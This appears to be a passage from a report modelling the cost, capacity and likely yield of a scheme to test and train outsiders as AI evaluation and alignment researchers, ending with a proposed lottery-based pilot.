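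BlueDot's review of its 2022 alignment course suggests a lower share. Of 342 graduates, 123 later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, 105 more than before the course. Only 20 of the 105, or 19%, had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied. Both figures come from people who had sought out AI safety. A scheme for complete outsiders might come closer to the 70% at Per Scholas.

Hiring rates depend heavily on how long after a program they are measured. At the end of ARENA's autumn 2025 course, four of the 27 participants had confirmed offers of full-time technical safety work, and most of the rest were applying or about to. In an earlier ARENA cohort, four of 33 people made that move immediately. Later counts are higher. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. The figure is 47 to 68% for TARA after a year, including fellowships, and over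 80% for Astra.

Estimates of how many trainees the field could supervise are mostly guesswork. METR and the British AI Security Institute have about 135 technical staff between them, and *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists another 19 at Apollo Research. If one in five of these people could supervise a beginner, there would be about 30 supervisors for evaluation research. The other technical organisations on that list have about 500 staff, of whom perhaps one in eight could supervise a newcomer to alignment research. Most of these supervisors already have fellows or junior colleagues, so each could take on only a few more trainees.

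In the table, M marks a figure measured in an AI safety programme, B marks one borrowed from another field, and A marks an assumption. Many of the figures are rounded.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 2,000 (B) | 10,000 (A) | 25,000 (B) |
| Admitted to training, evaluation | 2% (B) | 2% (B) | 2% (B) |
| Admitted to training, alignment | 0.2% (A) | 0.2% (A) | 0.2% (A) |
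| Reach the standard, evaluation | 40% (A) | 70% (B) | 90% (M) |
| Reach the standard, alignment | 25% (A) | 44% (A) | 60% (A) |
| Hired | 25% (B) | 50% (M) | 80% (M) |
| Would not have entered anyway | 20% (M) | 40% (M) | 70% (B) |
| Supervisors, evaluation | 30 (A) | 30 (A) | 60 (A) |
| Extra trainees per supervisor, evaluation | 0.1 (A) | 0.5 (A) | 1 (A) |
| Posts needing little supervision, evaluation | 0 (A) | 5 (A) | 30 (A) |
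| Supervisors, alignment | 60 (A) | 60 (A) | 60 (A) |
| Extra trainees per supervisor, alignment | 0.05 (A) | 0.2 (A) | 0.5 (A) |
| Posts needing little supervision, alignment | 0 (A) | 0 (A) | 0 (A) |

The 70% and 90% for evaluation are the completion rates of Upskill in Cyber and TARA, respectively. Both are probably too high, because some people who finish a course may not satisfy an employer. The 30 extra posts in the high scenario are a third of the 90 evaluators that a law like the Massachusetts bill might require.

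### What training costs

TARA was the cheapest course. *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* puts the cost of one more student at A$382, less than half the average, until the course needs another teaching assistant. That covers teaching one day a week but no stipend. *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* records an Open Philanthropy grant of about $1 million for ARENA's full-time course. If the grant paid for two or three courses of 30 people, each place cost $11,000 to $17,000, also without a stipend.

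Supervised research costs more. MATS now gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, and covers housing, food and travel. Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million for research projects in the winter 2024–25 cohort, or about $29,000 for each of the 80 fellows MATS expected.

A reasonable guess for training someone in evaluation is therefore $40,000, which would cover a course like ARENA's, a 12-week placement at MATS's stipend and some computing. For alignment research, $100,000 would also cover the full computing budget, housing and about six more months of support. Holton and Yagudin found that grants for people learning AI safety research paid an average of $53,000 a year.

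### Three scenarios

The costs below cover selection and the training of everyone who takes part, including people who drop out, find no job or would have entered the field anyway. For evaluation, the costs are based on organisers training only enough people to fill the available capacity.

| Scenario | Supply | Capacity | People added a year | Months from test to first useful work | Cost per added person |
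|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, low | 0.8 | 3 | 1 | 12 | $2 million |
| Evaluation, middle | 28 | 20 | 20 | 6 | $300,000 |
| Evaluation, high | 252 | 90 | 90 | 4 | $85,000 |
| Alignment, low | 0.05 | 3 | 0 | 24 | $13 million |
| Alignment, middle | 1.8 | 12 | 2 | 18 | $1.8 million |
| Alignment, high | 17 | 30 | 17 | 12 | $480,000 |

For example, in the middle scenario for evaluation, 10,000 tests lead to 200 admissions. Of those admitted, 140 reach the standard and employers hire 70, including 28 who would not otherwise have entered the field. But 30 supervisors with room for half a trainee each, plus five posts that need little supervision, provide only 20 places.

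The low and high scenarios are more extreme than a usual range of uncertainty, because every input is unfavourable in one and favourable in the other. The middle scenario may slightly underestimate supply, since past hiring rates already reflect a shortage of jobs.

Twenty more evaluators a year would add noticeably to the roughly 155 technical staff at METR, Apollo and the British institute, but the number is small compared with the 160 to 200 jobs that technical safety organisations might create in a year without any such scheme. At $300,000, each new evaluator would cost less than a year of METR's top salary. The training might also help people who would have entered the field anyway to start sooner or do better work.

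The alignment figures are much harder to defend. Holton and Yagudin estimated that AI Safety Camp spent only about $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher it produced. They used mainly publication records to count careers that had plausibly changed, and did not check whether the people had found jobs. Even so, the cost gap is so wide that a funder who wants more alignment researchers should probably try cheap part-time projects before mass testing.

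### How soon the numbers could grow

The months in the table are assumptions based on how long existing programmes take. ARENA took about six weeks from opening applications to making decisions, and participants needed six weeks' notice before the five-week course began. An evaluation trainee could therefore start a placement about four months after applications open and be doing useful work by the sixth month. A scheme that opened in January 2027 would have its first useful evaluators around July. Its first alignment researchers would follow in the middle of 2028, by which time, on the shortest forecasts, AI would have replaced human researchers.

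Trainees can eventually become supervisors, as some of AI Singapore's apprentices did. If, after two years, each pair of the first 20 evaluators could supervise one trainee, capacity would rise from 20 to 30 in the third year, and the supply of 28 would become the limit. The scheme would then add 68 evaluators in three years instead of 60, assuming none left. This steady growth would be too slow to meet a sudden legal requirement for testing.

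### What happens if one input doubles?

| Scenario | Input that adds most people when doubled | People added a year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, low | Any supply input | 0.8 → 1.6 |
| Evaluation, middle | Supervisors, or trainees per supervisor | 20 → 28 |
| Evaluation, high | Supervisors, or trainees per supervisor | 90 → 150 |
| Alignment, low | Any supply input | 0.05 → 0.1 |
| Alignment, middle | Any supply input | 1.8 → 3.5 |
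| Alignment, high | People tested, or share admitted | 17 → 30 |

In the middle scenario for evaluation, testing twice as many people would add nobody. Doubling the number of supervisors would raise capacity to 35 people, but the scheme could then supply only 28. Organisers should therefore recruit supervisors before they advertise the test.

The model multiplies its supply inputs, so the same percentage change in any of them has the same effect, but some are harder to change than others. Doubling the number of people tested doubles the number of people added only if the scheme also doubles its work samples, trials and training places. If the number of places stays the same, even doubling the share of people who could learn alignment research has a modest effect. If that share were 4% of the 10,000 people instead of 2%, 12 of the 20 trainees would succeed instead of 9.

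The share hired may be the easiest to raise. In a survey analysed by MATS (2026), 32 alumni said the programme had helped them by increasing their research or technical skill, 30 by strengthening their CV and 21 through a mentor's reference. A scheme could therefore raise the share hired without improving its teaching, by providing references and agreeing on jobs with employers in advance. It could also raise the share who would not have entered the field anyway by excluding people who have already applied to a safety programme.

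### If a few people produce most of the research

Some added researchers will contribute much more than others, which a head count doesn't show. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly 1/*n*² of the number with one. For every 100 authors with one paper, there were about 25 with two and one with ten. AI safety may be similar, since ML4Good guesses that a fifth of a class often has most of the impact.

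*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* allows for such differences by weighting research years by the person's ability and productivity, the relevance of the work and the chance of staying in the field. A programme's benefit is the difference between the weighted total with and without it. This is better in principle than counting researchers, but every weight is a guess.

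A simple model shows how concentration affects the value of a test. Let *z* be a person's research ability in standard deviations from the average, and let output be e^(σ*z*), so that each step up in ability multiplies output by the same factor. A larger σ means that fewer people produce most of the work. If a test has validity *r* and the scheme accepts a share *p* of applicants, those above a cutoff of *c* standard deviations, then

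average output of those accepted / average output of all applicants = Φ(σ*r* − *c*) / *p*,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve below *x*.

With σ = 1, the top fifth of people produce 56% of all output, close to the guess from ML4Good. The top 5% of applicants on a test with a validity of 0.3 then have an average output 1.8 times that of all applicants. With σ = 0.25, the top fifth produce only 28% of output, and the top 5% on the same test average less than 1.2 times the output of all applicants. Even a weak test is therefore more valuable when a few people produce most of the output. There is also more reason to test many people, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

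A weak test also misses most of the exceptional people. Of the ten most able among 10,000, only about four would score in the top 1,000 and reach the work sample. Later assessments may miss some of those four. Lawrence Chan collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The average rating hardly changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who turned out best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A scheme that kept only the people with the highest early ratings might have rejected both, although these are one person's judgements.

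The argument for wide testing is weaker still if the most productive people would have entered the field anyway, or if they owe their success to good mentors and lucky projects, because no test could predict that luck. Overall, the concentration of output among a few people strengthens the case for cheap tests in places where fellowships do not recruit, followed by many short trials. It does little to support training hundreds of alignment researchers, because most of them would contribute little even if they all found jobs.

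### A pilot with places by lottery

A pilot should begin with AI evaluation, where supervisors can judge the work within months. About 60 trainees would be enough to replace the weakest guesses with rough measurements:

1. Test 2,000 working adults in software, security and statistics who have never applied to an AI safety programme.
2. Invite 300 to a supervised work sample. Choose 240 for their high scores and 60 at random from everyone else, to find out how many capable people the test misses.
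3. Set a minimum standard in advance and find 120 people who meet it. Draw lots to give 60 of them places, and follow the other 60 as a control group.
4. Give the 60 trainees a five-week course and a 12-week paid placement on real evaluations.
5. Find out what all 120 are doing a year after the lottery, from public profiles and employers, with a paid survey for anyone who cannot be traced.

At $40,000 per trainee, the pilot would cost about $2.5 million. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving will grant about $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so it could pay for the whole pilot with about 0.25% of that year's AI safety grants.

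The placement would also test how many trainees one supervisor can handle. Twenty supervisors could each take two or four trainees, again by lottery, and record the hours they spend. Outside evaluators would grade the trainees' work without knowing the group sizes. If trainees in groups of four did nearly as well as those in groups of two, the field could take on many more beginners than the middle scenario allows. Some of the supervisors could be people MATS turned down as mentors.

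The control group would show how many people enter AI evaluation without the scheme. If 5% of the control group did so, 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 22%. But in the middle scenario, 35% of trainees would get jobs and 21% would have got them anyway, and detecting that difference would take about 160 people in each group. The organisers should therefore plan to repeat the pilot twice and pool the results. A single round with no significant difference would not prove that the scheme had failed.

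The cheap test's validity would also remain uncertain. With 60 trainees, a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and graded work would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05 to 0.52. The 300 work samples would give a better early indication of whether the test is useful.

A lottery will disappoint some good applicants. The organisers could admit the ten strongest directly and leave them out of the comparison, so that supervisors do not lose them to chance. In an online discussion of such lotteries, one person suggested giving a certificate to people who qualified but lost the draw. If the certificate helped them find jobs, though, the training would look less effective. Promising them a place in a later cohort would also distort the comparison, because some would wait for it instead of looking for work. Paying the control group for their time and giving them their work-sample results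 after the follow-up would affect the comparison less.

The pilot could provide evidence on trainees' skill and how much time supervisors spend about seven months after the first test, and on jobs after 15 months. It could not determine how many people can learn alignment research, which would take far more tests and several years of results. But supervisors could offer their best few trainees a small research project of their own and see how many find a question worth pursuing.
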